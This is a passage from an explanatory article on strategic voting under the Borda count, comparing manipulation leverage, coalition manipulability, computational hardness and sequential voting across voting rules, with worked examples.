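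The last voter can sometimes change the winner by creating a tie. Suppose two ballots read B>A>C and the last voter's true ranking is A>B>C. If that voter is sincere, B wins with 5 points to A's 4. If the voter submits A>C>B instead, A and B have 4 points each, C has 1, and an alphabetical tie-break elects A. The three-option result doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem applies only to rules that always return one winner. With a tie-break, the Borda count is such a rule and can be manipulated with three options, but only when the tie-break decides the result with the sincere ballot, the insincere ballot, or both.

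The proof also depends on the equal steps of the Borda scale. Under the Dowdall system, suppose two ballots read B>A>C and one reads A>B>C, and the last voter's true ranking is C>A>B. If the last voter votes sincerely, B wins with 2.83 points to A's 2.5 and C's 2. If they submit A>C>B instead, A rises to 3 and B stays at 2.83, so A wins outright with only three options.

One voter can overturn a larger Borda lead when there are more options. Suppose there are m options and the voter sincerely ranks Y above X by d places. The sincere ballot adds d more points to Y than to X, while the most extreme lie, ranking Y first and X last, adds m − 1 more. Lying therefore improves Y's total relative to X's by m − 1 − d points, so Y can become sole winner only if X's lead with the sincere ballot counted was at most m − 2 − d. If the voter sincerely ranks Y directly above X, the limit is m − 3, which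 is 0 with three options, 1 with four and 7 with ten.

Under the formula, a manipulation can succeed only if the totals are close and the voter has room to bury the winner. In the committee, B led A by one point, the largest lead that a fifth member whose true ranking put A and B in adjacent places could overturn. A member whose true ranking was A>C>B>D would have had less to gain, because that ranking already puts B two places below A. A member who sincerely put A first and B last could not widen the gap between them any further.

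Even when both conditions hold, a third option may keep the voter's favourite from winning outright. This happens in the smallest four-option example, from Macmillan's *An Introduction to Manipulability*. It has two voters, since a lone voter would always get their favourite. The first ranks the options A>B>C>D and the second B>C>A>D, so B wins with 5 points to 4 for A, 3 for C and 0 for D. If the first voter only moves B to last place, B falls to 3, but C moves up to second and ties with A on 4. To elect A outright, the voter also has to swap C and D. The ballot A>D>C>B gives A 4 points, B and C 3 each, and D 2. The exact test produces this ballot directly because it places C, which has more points from the other ballot, below D.

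Macmillan extends this example to larger elections by adding pairs of opposite ballots, which cancel out, so it covers every even number of voters. Extra options can go at the bottom of both original ballots. For odd numbers, one can start from the committee's first two ballots and the fifth member's. With these three ballots, a sincere last ballot elects B by 8 points to 7, while A>C>D>B elects A by 7 to 6. So with four or more options and at least two voters, there is always some profile at which one voter can replace a sole Borda winner with a sole winner the voter prefers.

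### Incomplete ballots

Voters can sometimes hurt a rival without ranking it last. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) lists two ways voters exploit the Borda count: ranking their favourite's nearest rival last, and deliberately leaving some candidates unranked. Incomplete ballots are common where the rules allow them. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2014) reports that only 8.3 per cent of the 43,941 voters in Dublin North ranked all 12 candidates at Ireland's 1992 general election, which used a different ranked method. The median voter ranked four.

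Election organisers then have to decide how to score the options a voter leaves out. There are three usual methods. The "untreated" count gives the ranked options their normal points and the rest nothing. The "averaged" count, which Michael Dummett proposed, also gives the ranked options their normal points but divides the remaining points equally among the unranked ones. The "modified" count gives a voter who ranks k options only k points for the first, k − 1 for the second and so on. If the committee's fifth member ranks A and nobody else, the three methods give three results:

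| Method | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 | A wins |
| Averaged | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Modified | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 | B wins |

Under the untreated count, the fifth member gets the same result as by burying B, without putting any applicants in a false order. Leaving options out can also achieve what no complete ballot can. Suppose two ballots are in, B>A>C>D and C>D>B>A, which give B and C 4 points each and A and D 2 each. The last participant wants A to win. Ranking A first raises A to 5, but a complete ballot must also give at least one point to B or C, so one of them reaches at least 5 too. A ballot naming only A leaves both on 4, and A wins. Under the untreated count, c can win exactly when S(c) + m − 1 is more than the strongest rival's total.

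Whether last place is worth 0 points or 1 makes no difference when ballots are complete, but it can matter when voters leave options unranked. Fox and Bruyns define the untreated count with m points for first place, 1 for last and 0 for unranked options, so leaving a rival out hurts it more than ranking it last. Under this rule, the three-option theorem no longer holds. Suppose again that two ballots are B>A>C and the last voter's true ranking is A>B>C. With 3, 2 and 1 points, the sincere ballot gives B 8 points and A 7. If the voter names only A, B drops to 6 and A wins with 7.

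The modified count removes this opportunity. If a voter ranks only k of the m options, completing the ballot gives each ranked option m − 1 − k more points and each unranked option at most that many. A complete ballot is therefore at least as good for the voter's preferred option against every rival. The fifth committee member can still elect A by burying B, but gains nothing by leaving options unranked.

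The disadvantage is that a short ballot counts for less. A voter who names one option out of ten gives it 1 point, while someone who ranks all ten gives their first choice 9. Fox and Bruyns object that this pressures people to rank candidates they know nothing about, and mention a 2021 mayoral election in East Hampton in which as many as 66 candidates may have appeared on the ballot. They prefer the averaged count, which gives every ballot the same total points and reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the reward for naming only one candidate. The untreated count has the opposite problem, because it becomes a plurality vote if everyone learns to name only their favourite. Narodytska and Walsh quote an account that members of the French Academy manipulated Borda's method by shortening their lists.

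### Preferences that leave nothing to gain

Some restrictions on preferences make the Borda count strategy-proof. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi, starts from a single ranking, such as ABCD, and allows only the rankings that result from repeatedly moving the last option to the top: DABC, CDAB and BCDA. All the permitted rankings that place one option above another do so by the same number of places. For example, A is one place above B in every ranking except BCDA, where B is three places above A. So if B wins when a participant who prefers A votes sincerely, no other permitted ballot from that participant would help A catch up.

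This protection works only if the person running the count rejects every ballot outside the permitted set. The committee member's lie, A>C>D>B, would be invalid, but so would three of the other four members' ballots if the permitted set started from ABCD. Barbie and colleagues also proved that no less restrictive set would work if every option must come first in at least one permitted ranking and the protection must hold for every tie-break. With ten options, only ten of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings would be permitted. Two members who agree on everything except the order of their last two choices could not both vote sincerely.

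When the options lie along a line, the median is protected from manipulation, but the Borda count is not. If the order is A, B, C, the possible rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, and Borda can be manipulated when voters may hold any of these. With three options, the sets of rankings that protect Borda are exactly those that can produce majority cycles, such as ABC, CAB and BCA. A group with these preferences could use Borda without fear of manipulation but might have no Condorcet winner.

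Fixing one suitable tie-break in advance allows a few more sets. One of them is ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA with alphabetical tie-breaking. If one voter submits each ranking, all four options have 6 points and A wins. The third voter prefers D to A and could try to make A lose by ranking it last and submitting DCBA. B and D would then have 7 points and A and C would have 5, so the tie-break would elect B, which this voter likes least. If the tie-break order were A, D, B, C instead, the same false ballot would elect D.

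### When burying backfires

Burying is safe for a last participant only if they know the correct totals. Suppose the fifth committee member relies on notes from an earlier discussion and doesn't know that the second member has since moved C from last place to first, changing B>A>D>C to C>B>A>D. The real totals before the fifth ballot are 6 for A, 8 for B, 8 for C and 2 for D. A sincere ballot would elect B, the fifth member's second choice, with 10 points to 9 each for A and C. Burying B with the ballot A>C>D>B instead elects C, the fifth member's third choice, with 10 points to 9 for A and 8 for B.

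Under the mistaken totals, the ballot A>D>C>B looked just as good, and it would have done less harm because A and C would have tied on 9 points. The exact test selects that ballot because it gives the fewest points to the rivals with the highest totals. A manipulator who is unsure of the count has good reason to prefer it to other ballots that appear to work.

Several like-minded voters can also get a worse result than if they had voted sincerely, when each votes strategically without knowing what the others will do. Suppose two ballots are in, B>C>A>D and C>B>D>A, and three more voters all prefer A>B>C>D. If all three vote sincerely, B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If one of them submits A>C>D>B instead, A wins with 10 points to 9 each for B and C. But if all three submit that ballot, B falls to 5 and C wins with 11 points to A's 10. Each voter's choice would have worked if the other two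 had been sincere. If they had used A>D>C>B as the insincere ballot, A would have won whether one, two or all three of them submitted it.

Sometimes the manipulators need to submit different ballots. Suppose two voters want A to win, and A stays ahead only if their ballots together give B, C and D no more than 2 points each. Two identical ballots would give the rival in second place 4 points, but A>B>C>D and A>D>C>B give each rival exactly 2. Finding such a pair can be very difficult when there are many options. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) proves that the problem is NP-hard for two manipulators, although it is easy for one. This offers little protection in practice, because the paper's approximate methods found the smallest successful group of manipulators in 99 per cent of the cases tested.

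Burying does the most damage when opposing groups use it against each other. Suppose six voters rank the options A>B>C>D and five rank them B>A>C>D. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 28 points to 27 for B, 11 for C and none for D. If only the five bury A by submitting B>C>D>A, B wins with 27 points to A's 18. If the six also bury B by submitting A>C>D>B, the totals become 18 for A, 15 for B, 22 for C and 11 for D. C wins, although all eleven voters prefer both A and B to C.

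## How exposed Borda is compared with other voting rules

Cases like this have given the Borda count a reputation for being easy to manipulate. "Easy to manipulate" can mean that a voter can gain a lot by lying, that voters often have a chance to gain by lying, that they need little information to find a lie that works, or that several manipulators can easily coordinate their ballots. When voters far outnumber options, a voter gains less by lying under Borda than under almost any other rule. By the other three measures, Borda is usually easier to manipulate than its main rivals.

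### How many honest votes a lie is worth

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare two ways a voter can get a better result, lying and bringing along more voters with the same preferences. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest k such that adding k or more copies of a voter's sincere ballot always gives that voter a result at least as good as their best lie would. A strategy-proof rule has a leverage of 0.

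The committee's fifth member elected A by burying B. If that member had voted sincerely, B would have led A by 11 points to 10. One extra copy of the sincere ballot would have tied them at 13, and a second would have put A ahead by 16 to 15. If B wins ties, electing A without burying B would therefore have taken two extra sincere ballots.

With m options, a lie under Borda never achieves more for a voter than m−2 extra copies of their honest ballot, however many people vote. Suppose a lie elects Y instead of X. The previous section showed that a lie can improve Y's total relative to X's by at most m−2 points, so with honest voting Y was at most m−2 points behind X, and no further behind any other option. Each extra honest ballot gives Y at least one point more than any option the voter likes less, so after m−2 of them none of those options is ahead of Y. Only X can still be tied with Y, and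 in that case the lie must also have produced a tie between them, which the tie-break settled in Y's favour, as it would again here.

Under plurality, one voter's lie can change a result that would otherwise take extra honest votes equal to about half the electorate to change. Suppose 50 voters choose B, 50 choose C, and one voter ranks the options A>B>C, with ties going to C. C wins if the last voter honestly votes for A, but B wins if that voter chooses B instead. Extra voters with the same ranking who voted honestly would add votes only to A, so they wouldn't change the result until A passed C, which would take 50 of them.

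Instant-runoff voting can be twice as bad. Suppose one voter ranks the options A>B>C>D, 25 rank them B>C>D>A, 25 C>D>B>A, and 50 put D first, with ties resolved in D's favour. If everyone votes sincerely, A is eliminated first and then C. C's ballots then pass to D, which wins. If the first voter puts C on top instead, B is eliminated before C, B's ballots pass to C, and C beats D by 51 to 50. Voting honestly, that voter would need 100 added copies of their ballot to elect an option they prefer to D, because with 99 D still wins on a tie-break.

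| Rule | Leverage with n voters and m options | 101 voters, 4 options |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m−2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n−1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Maximin | about n(m−2)/(m−1) | 67 to 69 |
| Copeland | n−2 or n−1 | 99 or 100 |
| Instant runoff | n−1 | 100 |
| Anti-plurality | unlimited | unlimited |

These are worst cases, and some of the proofs assume particular values of n and m. Anti-plurality has unlimited leverage because its ballots don't distinguish a voter's first choice from their second. If all voters rank the options A>B>C and ties go to B, one voter can elect A by vetoing B, but adding any number of honest ballots leaves A and B tied, so B still wins.

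The definition is worded "k or more" because extra honest votes can backfire. In an instant-runoff example with 27 voters and five options, Berker and colleagues describe a voter whose sincere ballot elects her fourth choice. Three extra copies of that ballot elect her second choice, ten elect her last, and twenty elect her favourite.

In a large electorate, a lie can be worth more honest votes under any Condorcet rule than under Borda. Suppose that n is odd and that (n−1)/2 voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Whoever wins, one group gets its last choice. Suppose it is the ABC group, so C wins. Now remove all but one of that group's members, which leaves n voters. If the remaining member submits BCA, a majority puts B first and B wins. If the other members returned and everyone voted honestly, C would win again. The lie is therefore worth at least (n−1)/2 honest votes. The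 same argument applies to instant-runoff voting and any other rule that follows the majority when voters submit only two different rankings.

Berker and colleagues also prove that if any voting rule treats all voters alike, lets every option win at some profile, and has a leverage of at most K for electorates of every size, then K is at least m−2. Borda reaches this limit exactly. The numbers on a Borda ballot suggest why it is hard to improve on. The ballot A>B>C>D puts each option one point ahead of the next, so A is three points ahead of D. An honest ballot may therefore separate two neighbouring options by one point when a lie could separate them by three. The general proof, which the paper says came out of repeated interactions with the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, ends with a similar calculation. The effects of a ballot on neighbouring pairs around a cycle of m options add up to zero,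 so one pair has to offset the other m−1.

The theorem depends on its conditions. A rule that discards all but three fixed options and runs Borda on those has a leverage of 1, but the discarded options can never win. K must also hold for every electorate size, so some rules can still do better in small groups. With five voters and ten options, plurality has a leverage of 2 and Borda 8. Either plurality or Borda always has the lowest leverage among positional scoring rules, and it is Borda whenever m−2 is less than (n−1)/2. It is an open question whether some rule's leverage could grow more slowly than the electorate, for example with its square root.

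Low leverage has a practical benefit where people can acquire more votes, as shareholders can by buying shares. Suppose an organiser offers every voter m−2 extra votes for voting sincerely. Under Borda, no voter can then do better by lying, whatever the others do. Under a Condorcet rule, the offer can fail however many extra votes it includes. If three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and all accept k extra votes, the winner is one voter's last choice. Suppose C wins, which is the ABC voter's last choice. If that voter gives up the extra votes and submits BCA, there are k+2 ballots for BCA and k+1 for CAB, so B wins, which the voter prefers to C.

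On this measure, Borda is the best of the familiar rules for large electorates. But its low leverage does not deter the committee's fifth member, who has one ballot and cannot recruit two more members. Leverage also measures only the largest effect a lie can have, so a rule with low leverage may still give voters frequent opportunities to lie.

### How often a profitable lie exists

Any estimate of how often voters can manipulate a rule depends on how likely each profile is assumed to be. The simplest assumption, called impartial culture, makes every ranking equally likely for every voter. Close contests are then common, and if coalitions of any size can coordinate their lies, the share of manipulable profiles approaches 100 per cent for many rules as the electorate grows. Impartial culture is therefore little help in judging which rule is safer.

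Durand (2026) adds one parameter, θ, to this model in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* Each voter holds the same fixed ranking, say A>B>C>D, with probability θ, and otherwise a random one. Each rule has a critical value of θ. A coalition can almost always manipulate a large election if θ is below that value, and almost never can if θ is above it.

The critical value of θ for plurality is (m−2)/(3m−2). In a large electorate, A wins if everyone votes sincerely. Half the voters with random rankings prefer B to A, and they make up (1−θ)/2 of the electorate. If they all vote for B, B's share is larger than A's share of θ + (1−θ)/m as long as θ is below the critical value.

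The same reasoning gives a much higher value for Borda. The coalition puts B first and A last, which widens the gap between B and A on a member's ballot by (2m−4)/3 points on average. A leads by one point for each voter who holds the common ranking, because the random rankings cancel out. The coalition therefore succeeds if (1−θ)/2 × (2m−4)/3 > θ, or equivalently if θ < (m−2)/(m+1).

Maximin scores each option by its worst head-to-head result. After the coalition ranks A last, A's worst result is against a third option, where it keeps a share of θ + (1−θ)/3. B's worst result is against A, where it gets a share of (1−θ)/2. The coalition succeeds if θ is below 1/7, regardless of the number of options.

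| Rule | Critical value of θ | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 40% | 73% |
| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 20% | 29% |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality with a runoff | (m−3)/(5m−3) | 6% | 15% |
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With ten options, a coalition can still manipulate Borda when seven voters in ten agree on the entire ranking. In large electorates, instant-runoff voting is immune whenever θ is above zero. A then has more than an average share of first places however many options remain in the count, and Durand proved that an option with this property wins whatever a coalition does.

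No Condorcet rule has a critical value above 1/4. When a coalition tries to elect X instead of A, the voters who prefer A to X still vote sincerely. Those who prefer A both to X and to any given third option make up at least θ + (1−θ)/3 of the electorate. When θ is above 1/4, these voters are a majority, so A still beats every other option head to head. Borda's critical value is 1/4 with three options and higher with more, so in this model it is never safer than any Condorcet rule.

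The model is crude, since real voters don't divide into one bloc and a random remainder. But Durand tested it on Netflix preference data and election data from the American organisation FairVote, and reports that it correctly ranked most rules by how often a coalition could manipulate them. Its predictions were weaker for Bucklin, Coombs and other rules based on vetoes. Several earlier studies also found Borda more manipulable than other rules, as Berker and colleagues acknowledge.

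These figures assume that everyone who would gain from the manipulation joins in and nobody on the other side responds. A last participant usually controls one ballot, and one ballot matters less as the electorate grows. Suppose 100 voters rank four options at random. Under Borda, the gap between two given options then has a standard deviation of about 18 points, while one voter's dishonest ranking can raise the option they prefer relative to the other by at most two points. With 10,000 voters, the standard deviation is about 183 points.

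The spread of the totals grows with the square root of the number of voters, n, so the chance that one voter can manipulate the result shrinks like 1/√n. A lone manipulator therefore has about a tenth of the opportunities in an electorate a hundred times as large. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) shows that for many rules the chance for a group of B voters is on the order of B/√n. If there is also a common ranking, A's lead grows in proportion to the electorate, and the opportunities disappear much faster.

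Plurality can become more exposed than Borda when small coalitions manipulate the vote. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* compares positional rules under impartial culture and finds that plurality tends to need a smaller coalition than Borda. For example, suppose 100 voters choose among ten options, and the leader is one standard deviation ahead of a rival. Under plurality, that lead is about 4.5 votes, and five voters can overturn it by switching from hopeless favourites to the rival. Under Borda, the lead is about 43 points. A voter who sincerely ranks the rival just above the leader can reduce it by eight points, so six such voters are needed to overturn it. If everyone had to approve exactly five options, eight voters would be needed.

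Frequency studies therefore support the conclusion that Borda is more exposed to manipulation than instant-runoff voting and Condorcet rules when large coalitions can form and voters partly agree. Whether it is more exposed than plurality depends on the size of the coalition and how similar the voters' preferences are.

### Approval voting

Durand leaves approval voting out because its ballots aren't rankings. Researchers often replace it with k-approval, under which every voter must approve exactly their top k options. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski (2022) compare rules of this kind profile by profile, so they need no assumptions about how common each profile is. They call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can manipulate it at every profile where someone can manipulate the other.

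Almost no pair of rules passes this test. For any two values of k, each k-approval rule is manipulable at some profile where the other is not. Teplova and Ianovski also study truncated versions of Borda, which give k points for first place, k−1 for second and so on, and nothing below kth place. This test can't rank these rules either, except for some when there are only two voters.

Plurality belongs to both families, and two examples from earlier sections show why it can't be ranked against Borda. In the five-member committee, the fifth member can manipulate Borda, but the members can't manipulate plurality, because B has three first places and the two members who put A first can't change that. With Borda's own 21 ballots and ties going to B, a single elector can manipulate plurality but not the Borda count.

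Ordinary approval voting lets voters choose how many options to approve, so the last participant never has to approve one option while leaving out another that it prefers. If c is the best option the participant can get elected, the participant can approve only c and everything it likes better than c. Then c wins, because it gains an approval and no worse option does.

If all five committee members approve their top two applicants, A and B tie with four approvals each. The fifth member can make A the sole winner by approving only A, which doesn't misstate the order of any two applicants. Under Borda, the same member had to rank C and D above B. Anyone who regards both approval ballots as sincere will conclude that approval voting never rewards a last participant for lying. Being last still helps, because the participant can use the other ballots to decide where to stop approving.

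### Finding a lie with partial information

Someone who votes last has complete information about the other ballots, but most voters have only a poll or a rough idea of how others will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how easily a manipulator can use such information to get a more favorable result. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples) of 26 sizes on elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

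Each network received numbers for how much its voter liked each candidate, together with one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the majority margin between each pair of candidates
- the winner of each pair, without the margin
- the winner of each pair, with the margins ranked by size
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely

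The network then assigned a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six candidates). Training rewarded it for putting probability on the rankings that gave its voter the best expected result. For the evaluation, Holliday and colleagues used its most probable ranking as the ballot and calculated the voter's average gain over voting sincerely. They generated the elections in three ways. One gave voters independent random preferences, another placed voters and candidates as points on a plane, and the third drew rankings that tended to resemble a common one.

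The eight rules were plurality, instant-runoff voting, Borda and five Condorcet rules. With limited information, the networks learned to manipulate Borda very profitably but had little success against instant-runoff voting. A manipulator who knew every ballot, however, could also profit considerably under instant-runoff voting. Overall, the most resistant rules were maximin (called Minimax in the paper) and Split Cycle. Split Cycle is a recent Condorcet rule that resolves majority cycles by discarding the weakest victory in each.

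Borda totals add up head-to-head votes, so a manipulator who knows the margins can work out the result of casting any ballot. The margins are not enough to do this under instant-runoff voting, which explains part of the difference between the two rules. It can't explain all of it, because the margins also determine the result under maximin, which resisted the networks best. Under Borda, lowering a strong rival always reduces its total, and the same simple lie works in many different elections.

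This result doesn't contradict Borda's high RAT-degree, which concerns only lies that can never hurt the voter who tells them. The networks were optimized for a good average result, so their lies could sometimes backfire.

The experiment suggests that Borda is more exposed than instant-runoff voting to manipulation by participants who vote on the basis of polls. It provides little evidence that instant-runoff voting resists manipulation by a last participant, who has the full information that made manipulation profitable. The networks were also deliberately general, with no built-in knowledge of voting, so their failure to learn a strategy doesn't prove that a different program or a person couldn't find one.

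### Controlling several late ballots

A participant who controls only the last ballot can use the one-ballot method from the previous section. With two or more ballots, that method can fail to find a solution even when one exists. Suppose the ballots C>D>B>A and D>B>C>A have been cast, giving A 0 points, B 3, C 4 and D 5. Ties go to A. One participant controls the last two ballots and wants A to win.

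Both ballots should put A first, which brings it to 6 points. B can then receive 3 more points without overtaking A, C can receive 2, and D 1. Below first place, the two ballots have to give out scores of 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. These add up to 6, the most that B, C and D can receive in total, so each must receive exactly its maximum.

The obvious method is to fill in one ballot at a time, giving the fewest points to the rivals with the highest totals. The first ballot is then A>B>C>D, which brings all three rivals to 5 points. The second ballot has to give one of them 2 points, so that rival finishes with 7 and beats A, which has 6. But the ballots A>B>D>C and A>C>B>D leave all four options on 6 points, and A wins the tie.

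The proof that this problem is NP-hard for two manipulators, mentioned in the previous section, uses elections like this one. Davies and colleagues translated another hard problem into them, that of finding two orderings of the numbers 1 to q whose sums, position by position, match a given list. The rivals' remaining room corresponds to the list, and the two late ballots correspond to the orderings. There is no slack, so one misplaced point makes the manipulation fail.

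An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2010), shows how much easier typical elections are to manipulate. The ballot-by-ballot method, which the paper calls REVERSE, isn't always optimal, but Zuckerman and colleagues proved that it never needs more than one ballot above the minimum. In the example, it succeeds with three.

The paper's two new methods pool the scores from all the late ballots and distribute them among the rivals, rather than filling in ballots one by one. The paper proves that the scores can always be sorted into proper rankings afterward, without changing any totals, if every rival receives as many scores as there are late ballots.

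One method, LSLG, repeatedly gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the lowest total. In the example, this produces the successful solution. B receives a 2 and rises to 5, then C receives a 2 and rises to 6. B and D, now both on 5, each receive a 1, and C and D receive the zeros.

When many ballots are alike, LSLG can need many more manipulating ballots than necessary, because it uses only the totals and ignores how many scores each rival must still receive. If 720 voters submit B>C>D>A, then 720 ballots of A>D>C>B are enough to elect A on a tie-break, but LSLG needs at least 757. LSLA avoids this problem by taking the points each rival can still receive without beating A and dividing them by the number of scores that rival must still receive. It then gives the rival with the highest average the largest score that fits.

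Davies and colleagues tested all three methods on more than 60,000 elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 other voters. In about half of them, voters had independent random rankings. In the rest, each new ballot had a good chance of copying an earlier one. They checked whether a method had used the fewest possible ballots by comparing its count with the other methods' counts, simple lower bounds and, where necessary, the result of an exhaustive solver.

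| Method | Optimal with random ballots | Optimal with similar ballots |
|---|---|---|
| REVERSE | 75% | 76% |
| LSLG | 83% | 42% |
| LSLA | 99% | 99.7% |

Worst-case hardness gives Borda little protection because it depends on elections in which the points must fit exactly, and most elections don't require an exact fit. It also depends on a large number of options. With four options, a ballot that puts A first can take only six forms, so a participant with two late ballots has only 21 combinations to try. Even when the best manipulation is hard to find, a manipulator using REVERSE needs at most one more ballot than the minimum.

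Two relatives of Borda are harder to manipulate in this sense. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda total, and Nanson's eliminates every option below the average. Both are Condorcet rules, and universities in Melbourne and Adelaide have used them in elections. Davies and colleagues proved that manipulating either rule is NP-hard even with a single ballot, and their quick manipulation methods worked much less well than on Borda. Instant-runoff voting is also NP-hard to manipulate with one ballot, but Toby Walsh, one of Davies's co-authors, found in experiments that it was easy in practice.

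## When everyone knows the order of voting

Voting last helps a participant who can treat the other ballots as fixed. In an open vote with a known order, however, the earlier voters can foresee how the last voter will respond and vote with that in mind, which may settle the outcome before the last voter's turn.

### A last voter with no influence

Suppose three voters choose among three options under plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks the options ABC, voter 2 BCA and voter 3 CAB. They vote aloud in that order, and each knows the others' preferences. Backward induction finds the result by working out voter 3's best reply to every pair of earlier votes, then voter 2's best vote given those replies, and then voter 1's.

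If voter 1 votes for A and voter 2 votes for B, A wins, because voter 3 won't vote for B, its last choice, and a vote for C would only create a three-way tie, which A wins. If voter 2 votes for C instead, voter 3 does too, and C wins. Voter 2 prefers C to A, so it votes for C. A sincere vote by voter 1 therefore elects C, voter 1's last choice, and so does a vote for C. If voter 1 votes for B, voter 2 does too, and B wins. Voter 1 therefore votes for B, and voter 3 gets its last choice despite having seen both other votes. If all three had voted sincerely, A would have won, which voter 3 prefers to B.

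The same method gives the result for every other order in which these three people could vote:

| Order | Winner | First to vote gets | Second to vote gets | Last to vote gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | B | 2nd choice | 1st choice | 3rd choice |
| 1, 3, 2 | B | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 1st choice |
| 2, 1, 3 | C | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 1st choice |
| 2, 3, 1 | C | 2nd choice | 1st choice | 3rd choice |
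| 3, 1, 2 | A | 2nd choice | 1st choice | 3rd choice |
| 3, 2, 1 | C | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |

Whoever votes last gets their worst option in four of the six orders, and whoever votes first never does.

Voting last is best if the others vote sincerely whatever the order. A participant's position then doesn't affect the others' ballots, so moving to the end only gives the participant more information. Voting early can be better when the others respond to the votes they see, because a public vote that can't be changed is a commitment. Suppose voter 1 could change its vote after hearing voter 2. If voter 2 voted for B, voter 1 would switch to A, and A would win. Voter 2 would expect this and vote for C, and voter 1 would end up with its last choice.

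### Stackelberg voting games

*Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) studies open votes of this kind with any number of voters. The games are named after an economic model in which one firm moves first and its rival responds. In these games, every voter knows the earlier votes and the preferences of everyone still to vote. A computer can solve such a game by working backward through the possible running totals, which are far fewer than the possible sequences of votes. For example, if eleven voters each vote for one of four options, there are more than four million possible sequences but only 364 different final counts.

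Plurality voting can elect a candidate whom almost everybody dislikes. Suppose four voters with the ranking CDAB vote first, then two with ABCD, then five with BCDA. A wins, although nine of the eleven voters rank A third or fourth. The sixth voter can always get B elected by voting for B, because the five remaining voters all like B best and six votes are a majority. A is the only candidate the sixth voter prefers to B, so the winner must be A or B whatever the first five voters do. The first six voters all prefer A to B and have enough votes to elect A, so they do, even though the other five rank A last. In head-to-head votes, A would lose to C and to D by 9 to 2 and beat only B, by 6 to 5.

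Xia and Conitzer prove that under every majority-consistent rule, meaning one that elects any option a majority puts first, the winner can lose all but one of its head-to-head contests in this way. The example relies only on six of the eleven voters being able to elect any option they agree on. Under the Borda count, six voters can't always do that. If they all rank A first, they give it 18 points, but they also have to give at least one of its three rivals 6 points or more, and the other five voters can then raise that rival to 21.

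These are worst cases. Xia and Conitzer also simulated elections under plurality and under veto (another name for anti-plurality), and compared the backward-induction winner with the sincere winner. To their surprise, more voters on average preferred the backward-induction winner. The last voter may still be worse off with that winner, as voter 3 was.

### Choosing when to vote

Backward induction requires voters to know each other's preferences exactly. *The Strategic Dis/advantage of Voting Early* (Dekel and Piccione, 2014) drops that assumption and lets voters choose when to vote. The model has three candidates, two voting periods and at least four voters, who pick a period before they learn their own preferences. Second-period voters see the votes from the first. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a lottery breaks ties. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely,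 and a voter gets 1 if their favourite wins, x if their second choice wins and 0 otherwise.

When x is low, voters stick with their favourite until it has no chance of winning. Dekel and Piccione prove that, with six or more voters, nobody then gains by voting early, and every equilibrium has the same outcome as one in which everyone votes in the second period. An early vote can't save a favourite, because supporters desert a candidate only after it has lost. It can eliminate a rival, but that rival's supporters are as likely to move to the other rival as to the favourite. The contest becomes a two-way race with more voters, so each vote is less likely to be decisive. In such a race, one vote is decisive half the time if two others vote at random, and three times in eight if four do.

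With five voters, one can benefit from voting last without making the others worse off. Suppose four people vote in the first period and split two to two between two candidates, while the fifth voter's favourite is a third candidate with no votes. If all five had voted at once, the fifth would have wasted a vote on that favourite and left the tie to be broken by lottery. By voting in the second period, the fifth can make their second choice win outright.

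When x is close to 1, voters mainly want to avoid their last choice, and they will abandon a favourite that could still win. Dekel and Piccione prove that in this case no pure-strategy equilibrium of the kind they study has everyone voting in the same period. A voter would do better to wait if everyone else voted early, in case the voter's second and last choices tied, and to go first if everyone else voted late. An early vote for A makes A the leader, which gives voters who like A second best a reason to support A against their last choice.

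With more periods, voters can have less obvious reasons not to vote for their favourite. Someone whose favourite leads narrowly may vote for their second choice so that the two lead together and later voters give up on the third candidate. It can even help to vote for one's last choice. Suppose 40 people vote, x is low, and the first 20 votes are 19 for C and one for A. The next person votes alone and prefers A to B and B to C. A vote for C makes it impossible for B to win, so B's remaining supporters have to choose between A and C. By direct calculation, voting for C instead of A raises A's chance of winning, though only from about one in ten million to about one in a million.

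*Strategic Sequential Voting* gives another reason to vote early. A voter with a strong preference can partly express it through the timing of the vote, and may sway later voters. Open sequential voting can also help voters coordinate. Without coordination, they may split their support and elect a Condorcet loser, an option that would lose to every other option head to head.

The best evidence from real elections concerns US presidential primaries, where each state decides its own date. Dekel and Piccione cite a 2010 analysis of polling data by Knight and Schiff, who found that early voters had significantly more influence than late ones. This counts against any general advantage of voting last, but it doesn't show that early voters had more influence because they could commit first. Later voters may treat early results as information about how good the candidates are, which Dekel and Piccione's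 model deliberately excludes. Many legislatures vote one member at a time, but Dekel and Piccione offer no data on whether the order of a roll call changes the outcome.

### Voting in the middle of the order

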